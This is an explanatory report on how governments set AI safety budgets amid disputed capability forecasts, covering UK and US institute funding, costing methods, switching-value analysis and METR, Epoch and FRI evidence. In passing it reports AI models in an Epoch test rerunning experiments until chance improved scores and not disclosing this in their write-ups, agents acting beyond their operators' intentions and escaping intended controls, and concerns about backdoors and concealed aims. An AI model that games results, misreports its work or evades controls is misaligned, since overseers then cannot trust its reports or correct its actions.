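# Deciding public funding for AI safety when forecasts of AI capabilities are disputed

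## What is being funded, and why the forecasts matter

AI safety research aims to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Governments, charitable foundations and AI companies all pay for it. It is hard for a government to decide how much to pay because well-informed people disagree about what AI systems will be able to do, how soon, and how dangerous the results will be. A capability forecast is a statement about what AI systems will be able to do by a given date, usually with a probability attached. Much of the argument over safety budgets is about which forecast to believe.

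The field has several branches. Alignment researchers look for ways to build AI that does what people intend and stays under their control. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings to try to explain its outputs. Evaluation means testing models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, ideally before release. Other researchers develop safeguards against misuse, such as using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.

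### What the money buys

The Alignment Project is a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most powerful AI models before their release. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and awarded 60 grants from a budget of £27 million, an average of around £450,000 each. Individual grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project*.

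One grant went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with the two communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should leave less room for deception or hidden aims. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are studying optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but nobody can easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford method follows a known probability distribution, and the project will test whether that makes training easier to steer. A third team, led by the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, is working on rules and incentives for AI systems, including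 what a system should remember and forget.

Safeguards against misuse can cost much more. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the UK government announced £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. That is nearly four times the funding for the whole Alignment Project.

Capability research, by contrast, tries to make AI systems able to do more. The two kinds of research overlap. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, counts as a safety technique but is also central to the products that AI companies sell. The Stanford team will check whether a change to its method speeds up training and improves performance, so a safety grant may well advance capabilities too.

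Regulation is easier to distinguish from safety research. Regulators set rules for companies, while researchers produce the knowledge and tools that make those rules workable. A rule against releasing dangerous models needs a test for danger, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that current methods do not reliably detect dangerous capabilities before release. Research cannot replace rules either, because without them a company can ignore safeguards that others publish.

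### Why companies may spend too little

AI companies have money, talent and direct access to the most capable models. Why should taxpayers fund any of this?

AI safety research has large upfront costs and produces knowledge that spreads easily to rivals, as Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*. This is part of the case for public funding. If a company spends £50 million finding a reliable way to detect deception in AI systems, it bears the whole cost, while its competitors can read the paper. Economists call something a public good when people can use it without paying and without using it up, and they expect markets to supply too little of such goods. Trout, who works at a firm that underwrites AI risks, thinks the shortfall is in exploratory work. Companies have refined human-feedback training extensively because it improves their products, whereas a new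 kind of AI system with provable safety guarantees would need breakthroughs, and most of the benefit would go to others.

The other part is that, as Bengio and colleagues note, many AI harms fall on third parties and legal liability for them is unclear. The cost of developing a product therefore leaves out some of its cost to society. This gap becomes enormous in a catastrophe, meaning an event that AI causes or enables and that kills a large share of a population, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, warned investors in October 2026 that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

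Competition makes both problems worse. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn modelled firms that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, each firm puts a larger share into speed as more rivals enter. Firms may keep racing even when the expected value of winning is negative, because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part.

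Theoretical models give mixed results on whether public research would calm such a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also derives conditions in which firms race towards expected losses, but in that model the gap between private and social interests narrows as safety research nears completion. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) is less encouraging. It models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the chance of disaster grows as capabilities pull ahead of safety. Even if safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can go, mutual racing can remain stable, meaning that neither firm gains by slowing down alone. If that is right, research can make a race less dangerous without ending it. All of these results depend on assumed payoffs, and nobody has measured the real ones.

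Governments face a similar temptation to wait for someone else to pay. If a country of 70 million people, less than 1% of the world's population, pays for a safeguard that protects everyone, more than 99% of the people protected live elsewhere. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) considers whether lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health carry over to AI.

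### The case that companies will do it anyway

Unsafe products are bad for business. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. Similarly, in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the AI minister calls trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption. Companies also spend their own money on safety. OpenAI gave £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, which Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also support. Anthropic has a legal motive as well, since its *Form S-1* (2026) commits its directors to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. On this view, a government grant risks paying for work that a company would have done anyway.

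Trout accepts much of this. Chatbots that invent facts annoy customers and slow adoption in fields such as finance, so the company that fixes the problem gains an edge. But customers can reward only the safety they notice. If a company cuts the chance of a rare catastrophe from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, none of its customers will see the improvement, even though it is valuable.

Trout's evidence of neglect consists of reports of hurried safety tests, OpenAI's closure of its team on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. None of this measures what companies spend, and an opinion survey is weak evidence of a market failure. The survey does offer some support, though. When its examples of safety research included everyday problems such as biased decisions, the total wanting more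 priority stayed the same but fewer respondents chose "much more", which suggests that they saw a bigger gap in work on catastrophes. The companies' donations are also ambiguous. They show real interest, but firms that cannot keep the benefits of research to themselves would also be expected to share its cost.

The argument for public money is strongest for exploratory research on rare and severe harms, and weakest for making chatbots more reliable. This may change, since CNAS (2026), a US security think tank, expects companies' demand for safety to rise or fall depending on how they pursue profit.

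### Expected value and deep uncertainty

The usual way to value protection against an uncertain harm is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results, which gives an expected value. The economist Charles Jones gives a simple example in an interview with Gilson (2026). US agencies generally value preventing one death at about $10 million. Removing a 1% chance that one person dies is therefore worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000, which is a large sum even though the death is unlikely.

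This works well when people agree on the probability, but disagreement can change the decision. In a hypothetical country of 70 million people, the treasury is planning a ten-year safety research programme and values preventing one expected death at £2 million. Two advisers are considering a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of the population, or 7 million people. The sceptical adviser puts the chance over ten years at 1 in 100,000, which gives 70 expected deaths and an expected loss of £140 million. The worried adviser puts it at 1 in 1,000, which gives 7,000 expected deaths and an expected loss of £14 billion. If the programme would remove 1% of the risk, it is worth £1.4 million by the sceptical adviser's estimate and £140 million by the worried adviser's. If it costs £20 million, only the worried adviser's estimate justifies funding it.

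Giving each adviser equal weight would value the programme at about £71 million, but equal weighting is itself a judgement about probability, and the sceptic has no reason to accept it. There is no record of AI catastrophes to consult, as two engineers arguing about floods could consult a century of river records. When the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, or on the model that would produce them, they face deep uncertainty. More arithmetic won't resolve it, but there are methods for choosing sensibly despite it.

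### Three futures and their budgets

Bengio and colleagues present four scenarios for 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The OECD considers all four plausible. Experts also disagree about how fast businesses and public services will put AI's capabilities to use. For a funder, these disputes reduce to three rough futures.

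In a slow-progress scenario, AI levels off not far above what it can do at the end of 2026. The OECD compares this to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. A modest budget looks sensible in this case, because the remaining problems are mostly familiar ones that companies have commercial reasons to fix. Public money would go to independent testing and to work on the misuse of existing systems. But slow progress also gives long projects, including doctoral training and attempts at wholly new designs, time to produce results, so a forecast of low danger does not automatically rule out long-term basic research.

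In another possible future, AI improves rapidly but adoption is gradual. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI which matches doctors in research settings often needs another three to five years before wide use. With adoption this slow, hospitals, banks and power companies would meet new failures a few at a time, and a funder could raise spending as evidence came in. More of the funding would go to testing AI in particular industries, tracking incidents and recovering from them. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues for building this kind of resilience to "normal AI accidents". Slow adoption would not delay misuse in the same way, because a criminal needs only access to a new model. Safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons would therefore have to keep pace with capability, even if most organisations adopted AI slowly.

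In the last future, AI takes over much of AI research, so each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. Parts of this are already visible. In the prospectus that Nolan reports, Anthropic said its models increasingly perform its research, including its safety research, and that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads AI that improves AI as the core of the company's business plan. This future changes the timing of funding the most, because money scheduled for year six may arrive after the important decisions have been made. That favours heavy spending early. The priorities would be ways to check research done by AI and to detect systems that conceal their aims. If people had grounds to trust AI systems with more of the work, some of the budget might move from salaries to computing power.

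Greater danger makes successful research more valuable, but a very short timetable may leave too little time for any research to succeed, so the fastest forecast does not always justify the largest budget. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions about the size of the risk, its timing and the effectiveness of efforts to reduce it. The best level of spending averaged slightly more than 8% of national income, but it was zero in about a third of cases, because the risk was negligible or spending did nothing to reduce it. These figures cover all measures against the risk, not only research.

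A funder therefore has four decisions to make, and it helps to take them in order. The first is how much to spend, which depends on what a lower risk is worth and how much of the risk research can remove. The second is whether to spend now or hold money back until more is known. The third is how to divide the money, because the same pounds cannot go both to hospital testing and to checking AI researchers, and people with different forecasts will want different things. The fourth is what evidence would change the plan. The Alignment Project shows why it is worth settling this early. In February 2026 the UK government said a second round would open that summer, but AISI has since said that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

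## How governments set the sums now

A treasury choosing an AI safety budget will probably look first at what other governments spend, but those figures are worth copying only if the reasoning behind them was sound. In Britain and the United States, officials and their advisers have mostly based their figures on the previous year's budget, a list of tasks or another country's spending, and seldom on an estimate of the risk.

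### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Safety Institute began in April 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. The government made it permanent that November. According to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the government would repeat the taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much. The paper gives no calculation for the original £100 million, but notes that no other country was spending more on AI safety.

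The next decision came in the 2025 Spending Review, which set departments' budgets for several years. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, AISI was allocated £240 million of the £2 billion for a plan to expand the use and development of AI in Britain. The same £2 billion had to pay for a twentyfold expansion of public computing for AI research and a new Sovereign AI Unit costing up to £500 million, so AISI was competing for money with projects meant to speed AI up.

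DSIT (2025) then divided the £240 million equally over four years. AISI would get £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, an amount that DSIT described as enough to "maintain current operations". A flat sum buys a little less each year as prices rise. By contrast, funding for the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports high-risk research in many fields, would rise from £184 million to £400 million over the same period.

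In September 2026 the AI minister told Parliament that, by AISI's own measurements, the length of the cyber tasks that the best models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. If the doubling continued for the four years of the settlement, the tasks would become nearly 800 times longer while AISI's budget stayed at £60 million. A testing budget doesn't need to grow 800-fold to keep up, but the operations of 2025 are unlikely to still be the right ones in 2030.

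### The October 2026 increase

The government changed course that autumn. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, announced an additional £120 million for AISI to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. The entry for AISI doesn't state the period the money covers or break down the costs. The money would raise AISI's planned funding by half, to £90 million a year, if spread evenly over four years, but would triple it for one year if spent all at once.

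The Budget followed on 28 October. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) reports the £120 million as part of a package of more than £700 million for AI safety and British technology firms. Most of the package is not for safety research. It includes £60 million for investing in British AI companies, £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses in critical infrastructure, and £165 million for biosecurity. A new National Agentic Security Unit, with £40 million, is closer to safety research. It will monitor AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) and respond when they get outside their intended controls. Some of this work may count as research, but much of it will be more like policing.

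The timing suggests that the government raised the sum in response to recent incidents at least as much as to AISI's trend line. Narayan's September statement described several incidents over the summer in which AI agents took consequential actions that their operators had not intended. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI itself had all reported cases. Hürriyet Daily News also gives security incidents during model testing as the background to the announcement. Raising a budget on new evidence is reasonable, and small incidents are good evidence, but a government that waits for incidents will act too late if the first serious one is a catastrophe.

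The Budget's financial test applies to the national accounts. HM Treasury's *Budget 2026* (2026) states that all its policies are fully funded over the forecast period, and that the government meets one of its main fiscal rules with £15 billion to spare in 2029–30. AISI's £120 million is less than 1% of that margin. The Treasury could have doubled or cancelled the sum without visibly affecting the public finances, so affordability cannot explain why it chose £120 million.

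The AI Security Institute raised the Alignment Project's £27 million by pooling public money with donations from companies. It also lists Canadian and Australian government institutes among the supporters. The size of a pooled fund depends on how much its members are willing to give, so another company could have enlarged this one without any change in the danger from AI.

### The American centre

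The US counterpart of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. It tests AI models and develops standards for measuring them. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same amount as in each of the previous two years.

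The centre has had slightly more than that to spend. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, also counts a $10 million loan from a federal fund for modernising government technology, spread over 2025 and 2026, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. For 2027 the president asked Congress for $27 million: an $11 million base plus $16 million for faster testing of new systems, evaluations of Chinese models and assessments of progress in the US and abroad. IFP notes that officials prepared this request before the 2026 release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which are much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks.

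Congress has also been considering H.R. 9363, a bill that would give CAISI a permanent legal basis and $20 million a year. A bill of this kind usually sets what an agency may receive, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the figure is too low. FedScoop reports that he proposed raising the figure to $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

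That reason doesn't favour $20 million over $100 million, because both figures are guesses about the same unknown need. Choosing the lower one makes sense if spending too much would do more harm than spending too little, or if a later increase could quickly make up the difference. The hearing gave some reason to doubt the second condition. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that CAISI struggles to recruit specialists who could easily earn more in private companies. The centre would therefore struggle to build a team quickly after a sudden increase in funding.

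Reports of US government spending on "AI" often give much larger sums. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) looked at federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 with "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in the description, and found that the government had committed $7.2 billion to them. The Department of Defense accounted for 98.9% of the contracts' potential value. CAISI's three $10 million appropriations, which cover roughly the same period, total less than half of 1% of the $7.2 billion. The defence contracts buy AI for the government to use, so their growth is a very poor measure of work to make AI safer.

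### Other public funders

Other funding figures need similar care. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main research funder, has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI for 2026 to 2030, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. This is more than six times AISI's planned £240 million for the same four years, but it covers all AI research, including mathematics and computer science. ARIA's budget is also for research in general. Its main contribution to AI safety is the Safeguarded AI programme, launched in 2024 with £59 million to seek mathematical guarantees about how an AI system will behave.

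Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$50 million over five years for a Canadian AI Safety Institute, which shares the acronym CAISI with the US body. That is C$10 million a year for a country of about 41 million people. Per person, Canada's commitment is several times the US appropriation but well below Britain's planned spending on AISI.

### Costing from the bottom up

A better way for a government to set a budget than repeating last year's figure is to list the tasks it wants done and estimate their cost. An analyst estimates how many people each task needs, multiplies by the cost of employing them, and adds the costs of computing, outside contracts, security and administration. IFP used this method to estimate costs for CAISI.

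IFP took its list of tasks mainly from the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and grouped them under four headings. To estimate staffing, it spoke to people at organisations that test AI and looked at similar institutions, including AISI. It took a salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale in Washington, and multiplied it by 1.8 to cover benefits, premises and other running costs, giving about $350,000 per person. It then added support staff and a percentage each for further overheads, contracts and computing.

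| Item | $ million a year |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | 3.5 |
| Developing tests and standards | 24.6 |
| Monitoring AI and running the tests | 13.7 |
| Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries | 10.2 |
| Leadership and support staff | about 12.7 |
| Further overheads (10% of the above) | about 6.5 |
| Contracts and grants (10% of the running total) | about 7.1 |
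| Computing (8% of the same running total) | about 5.7 |
| **Total** | **84** |

IFP gives the first four sums, the percentages and the total, and the other amounts follow from them. The four main tasks come to $52 million, enough for about 150 specialists at $350,000 each.

IFP also priced a smaller version at $26 million, close to the president's request for 2027. The smaller centre would run basic tests on new American and foreign models to check whether they can help with weapons, can hack, or contain backdoors (hidden behaviours that only a secret trigger sets off). It would have little capacity to work with industry or the intelligence agencies. For a budget-holder, this is the most useful part of the exercise because it shows what the next $58 million would buy, though not how much it would improve safety.

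The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy organisation in Washington, published a more ambitious plan in 2025. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre with 80 to 150 technical staff, costing $67–155 million a year plus $155–275 million to set up. If the smaller team goes with the lower budget and the larger team with the higher one, the annual budget is about $0.8 million to $1 million per technical employee, compared with less than $0.6 million in IFP's estimate.

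Security probably explains part of the difference. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, the numbers produced in training that are needed to run the model. A government that holds these becomes a target for foreign intelligence services. FAS therefore wants a facility cut off from outside networks and able to resist attacks by the most capable states. It warns that without adequate security, the centre could not safely hold the weights and its tests would be much more limited. The computers are a small part of the problem, because testing would need only 128 to 512 advanced chips, according to an estimate FAS cites, whereas Meta used 16,000 to train its Llama 3.1 model.

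The two plans also budget for different work. The FAS centre would do and fund research into keeping AI under control, and it would warn the president in an emergency. IFP follows the administration's list, which leans towards testing and standards. Neither organisation is wrong, because a bottom-up costing only estimates the cost of a mandate that someone has already chosen. If a government leaves alignment research out of the mandate, the costing will include no money for it.

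Bottom-up costings can also contain unlabelled forecasts. IFP assumes that its tests, once built, can run for many years without major updates, so engineers could build them early and then move to other work. This seems reasonable if AI progress slows down. But if the tasks that models can complete keep doubling in length every five months, a test that is difficult today may soon be too easy to distinguish between models, and the engineers will have to start again. The computing allowance has the same problem because it is 8% of staff and overhead costs, so it would not rise if testing a model required ten times as much computing.

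IFP says some of its staffing figures are conservative. For example, nobody yet knows how to test reliably for backdoors, and IFP thinks a centre could hire many more people to work on this before returns diminished. Planners can estimate the cost of a building or a set of routine inspections from the work required, but an open research problem has no fixed amount of work. They have to choose how many researchers to fund, and the list of tasks doesn't determine that number.

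FAS is more explicit about uncertainty. It says that nobody knows when AI will cross dangerous thresholds and that its plan should work across a range of timetables. Better testing is a good candidate for such a plan because, as FAS notes, people who doubt particular dangers often still support it. But the timetable also affects the sums. FAS wanted the centre at full strength by early 2027 and warned that the secure facility would take a long time to build. Someone who expected dangerous systems in 2040 could accept the same tasks but put off the most expensive building.

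### Copying another country's share

Benchmarking is much quicker. A government works out what share of its budget, or of some other total, another country spends, and applies that share at home. IFP calculates that if the US spent the same fraction of its government budget on CAISI as Britain spends on AISI, CAISI would get $850 million a year, ten times what IFP estimates the centre needs to do its job.

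The US equivalent of AISI's budget depends heavily on the measure used for comparison. AISI's £66 million for 2025/26 is about 0.005% of the UK's roughly £1.3 trillion in public spending. The same share of about $7 trillion in US federal spending is around $350 million, well short of IFP's figure. Excluding benefits and debt interest from the British total would raise the US equivalent, because AISI would be a larger share of the remaining budget. Matching Britain's spending per person gives around $430 million, and matching it as a share of the economy gives around $660 million. None of these is the correct benchmark, and people who want a large budget or a small one can find a reasonable measure to support it.

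A deeper objection is that benchmarking copies the other country's mistakes. AISI's £60 million a year is the cost of continuing what AISI was already doing, so scaling it to the size of another economy doesn't give an estimate of what safety requires. Some tests also cost much the same wherever they take place. Finding out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen takes similar staff and laboratory facilities in a small country as in one with five times as many people.

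A common share is still a simple way of asking each government to contribute fairly when governments are tempted to let others pay. NATO members used one when they agreed to aim to spend 2% of national income on defence. The target made it easy to see who was paying less, although it was no guide to how much defence was enough.

Benchmarking and bottom-up costing are also not fully independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence that either figure is right. IFP's $84 million is about £63 million, very close to AISI's planned £60 million. Some agreement was likely because IFP used AISI's staffing to check its own estimates and to set the number of support staff.

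### What the Treasury's rules would ask

These methods do not assess whether the mandate is in proportion to the danger. Ministers' public statements do not supply an estimate of that danger that a treasury could multiply by £2 million per life. In reply to a parliamentary question about AI systems escaping human control, Narayan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, said that many experts took the possibility seriously and that it "warrants close attention". When an MP asked how adequate the modelling of risks from advanced AI was, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described AISI's role.

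Narayan has a partial defence. AISI's job is to gather evidence about these risks, so it would be odd to demand that evidence before paying for the work. In 2023 the government had few other sources for it. The defence weakens as the institute gets older, because its findings ought by now to be affecting the size of its budget.

Britain already has rules for spending whose benefits are hard to measure. The Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, tells officials to compare several options and put a money value on costs and benefits where they can. Where they can't, they should describe the benefit alongside the figures. They can also price an option with and without that benefit, so that ministers can judge whether it is worth the extra cost. A risk that can't be quantified therefore still counts, but ministers have to judge how much, and in practice their judgement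 can depend on which danger has been in the news.

The Green Book has a more precise method for cases where officials have a formula but do not trust one of its inputs. They can calculate the switching value, the value of that input at which the recommendation changes. For the hypothetical country of 70 million people, the uncertain input is the chance of a catastrophe that would kill 7 million. A £20 million programme that removes 1% of the risk breaks even when that chance is 1 in 7,000 over ten years. The expected number of deaths is then 1,000, valued at £2 billion at £2 million each, and a 1% reduction is worth £20 million, the same as the programme's cost.

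The sceptical adviser's estimate of 1 in 100,000 is well below the switching value of 1 in 7,000, and the worried adviser's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is well above it. The switching value doesn't show who is right, but it narrows the argument to whether the chance is higher or lower than 1 in 7,000, so neither adviser has to defend an exact probability. It would also let Parliament see what a minister must believe for a proposed budget to make sense.

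The same check works for a budget copied from another country. Suppose the hypothetical treasury copies Britain, which has about the same population, and spends £60 million a year, or £600 million over ten years. The worried adviser expects losses of £14 billion, so the programme would have to remove a little over 4% of the risk to pay for itself. The sceptic expects losses of only £140 million and would reject the programme even if it removed the risk completely. If the treasury copies the US appropriation per head instead, it spends about £15 million over the decade. The programme would then have to remove about 0.1% of the risk on the worried adviser's figures and 11% on the sceptic's.

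These calculations count only deaths from one kind of catastrophe. AISI also works on ordinary cyberattacks and other lesser harms, and the sceptic might well pay for that work. But the calculations show how much a treasury assumes without checking when it copies another government's spending. It could spend £15 million or £600 million, depending on which government it copies, without asking either adviser for a forecast.

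## Turning conflicting forecasts into inputs for a budget

The hypothetical treasury can compare forecasts with the switching value of 1 in 7,000, but each of its two advisers has given only one number. Those numbers could differ because of one narrow disagreement or several. The treasury has to find out what the advisers disagree about before it can use their forecasts.

### Four disputes in one number

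Disputes about AI risk usually mix four questions: when a capability will arrive, how fast people will put it to use, how likely serious harm is once they do, and whether research can reduce that harm.

The answers to the first three multiply together to give the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the treasury asks its advisers for each one separately, and they give these answers for the next ten years:

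| | Worried adviser | Sceptical adviser |
|---|---|---|
| AI that can do most AI research arrives | 50% | 10% |
| If so, organisations give it wide control of important systems | 40% | 20% |
| If so, a catastrophe follows | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| **Overall chance** | **1 in 1,000** | **1 in 100,000** |

The advisers differ by a factor of 5 on arrival, 2 on use and 10 on harm. These factors multiply to give the 100-fold difference between their overall estimates.

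For the £20 million programme that would remove 1% of the risk, agreeing on when the AI will arrive would not change either adviser's recommendation. If the sceptic accepted the worried adviser's 50% for arrival, the sceptic's overall estimate would rise to 1 in 20,000, still too low to justify the programme. If the worried adviser accepted the sceptic's 10%, the worried adviser's estimate would fall to 1 in 5,000, still high enough to justify it. But if the worried adviser accepted the sceptic's figure for harm, the estimate would fall to 1 in 10,000, which is too low. With other figures, agreement on timing could change a recommendation, so it is worth doing this check before commissioning more work on timelines.

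The fourth question affects the 1%, the share of the risk that the research is assumed to remove. A worried adviser who still expects 7,000 deaths, but thinks the research would remove only 0.1% of the risk, values the programme at £14 million and rejects it.

### When the capabilities will arrive

The best-known measure of progress comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes with a 50% success rate.

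*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. If the doubling rate holds, horizons will grow tenfold in a year, to around 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, by November 2027.

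METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, even where few people or none completed the task. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at the current rate, an error of that size would move the date of any milestone by only about four months.

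A bigger dispute is whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published on AI use inside their own companies. At 80% reliability, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so real-world horizons would lag by about 18 months if they grew as fast as METR's. That lag matters little to a ten-year programme. But Naam also argues that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026, and if that continues, the lag will keep growing. Four months of data from one company is weak evidence of a long-run trend, though, and staff may give a model some tasks that nobody could complete as written.

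METR's results on less well-defined tasks are also weaker. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The newest models came close to the required standard, while those from a year earlier were clearly below it. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a likely reason for this unevenness. Epoch found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error.

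The scenario in which AI quickly takes over research depends on AI doing whole research projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this that Epoch ran in October 2026. Epoch chose a recent human-authored paper on a training method that the models had never seen, then asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a method that would do as well. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but it also slowed training, and Epoch's adjustment for this reduced the figure to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

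Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and neither made this clear in its write-up. Researchers had to check everything, which removes part of the benefit of handing over the work. Newer models that had probably been trained on the paper also failed to match it fully, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle. But this was a single task, and Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

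A few weeks later METR reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about Anthropic. It estimated that the company was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't check these figures properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

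The two findings are compatible because AI can speed up research well before it can do the whole job. Epoch tested AI working alone, while METR assessed a company of people and AI working together. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the report as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. A doubling of speed shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments hasn't stopped progress yet, but it could still do so later. A treasury that treats "research automated by 2028" and "superintelligence by 2029" as one forecast will miss the difference in how well the evidence supports them.

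### How fast people will use them

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the work by the standards Epoch applies to people. The best two models scored 65% on average. An employer can't necessarily save 65% of the wages, because somebody has to find and fix the faults in the models' work. This helps explain why AI's economic effects have grown more slowly than its test scores.

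Slow adoption across the economy is less reassuring about AI companies themselves, because they can use a new model before they release it and have strong reasons to. Forecasters should therefore estimate the use of AI in hospitals and power companies separately from its use in building more AI.

### How likely harm is, and whether research can help

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a non-profit that studies prediction, tried to resolve disagreement about harm through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023). From June to October 2022, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with outstanding records on shorter-term questions, mostly about world affairs) made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams and tried to persuade one another.

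The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 2.1%. For human extinction, the figures were 3% and 0.38%. Months of argument did little to narrow the gap.

Even the superforecasters were more worried than the treasury's worried adviser. Spread evenly over the period, 2.1% is about 1 in 360 per decade. Many forecasters would put less of the risk in the first decade, but the chance for that decade would fall below 1 in 7,000 only if it were less than about a twentieth of an even share. The treasury's two advisers illustrate how the methods work, but some published estimates fall outside their range.

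To study why the camps disagree, FRI then recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and discussion (Rosenberg et al., 2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). By the end, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. Their medians for severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing, were much closer, at 40% and 30%. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon and how suddenly things could go wrong.

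Surveys reach more people but give them less time to think. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports the headline result, a 50% chance by 2047 that AI could do every task better and more cheaply than people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) also reports that changing the wording from every task to automating every occupation moved the date to 2116, although an occupation is only a collection of tasks.

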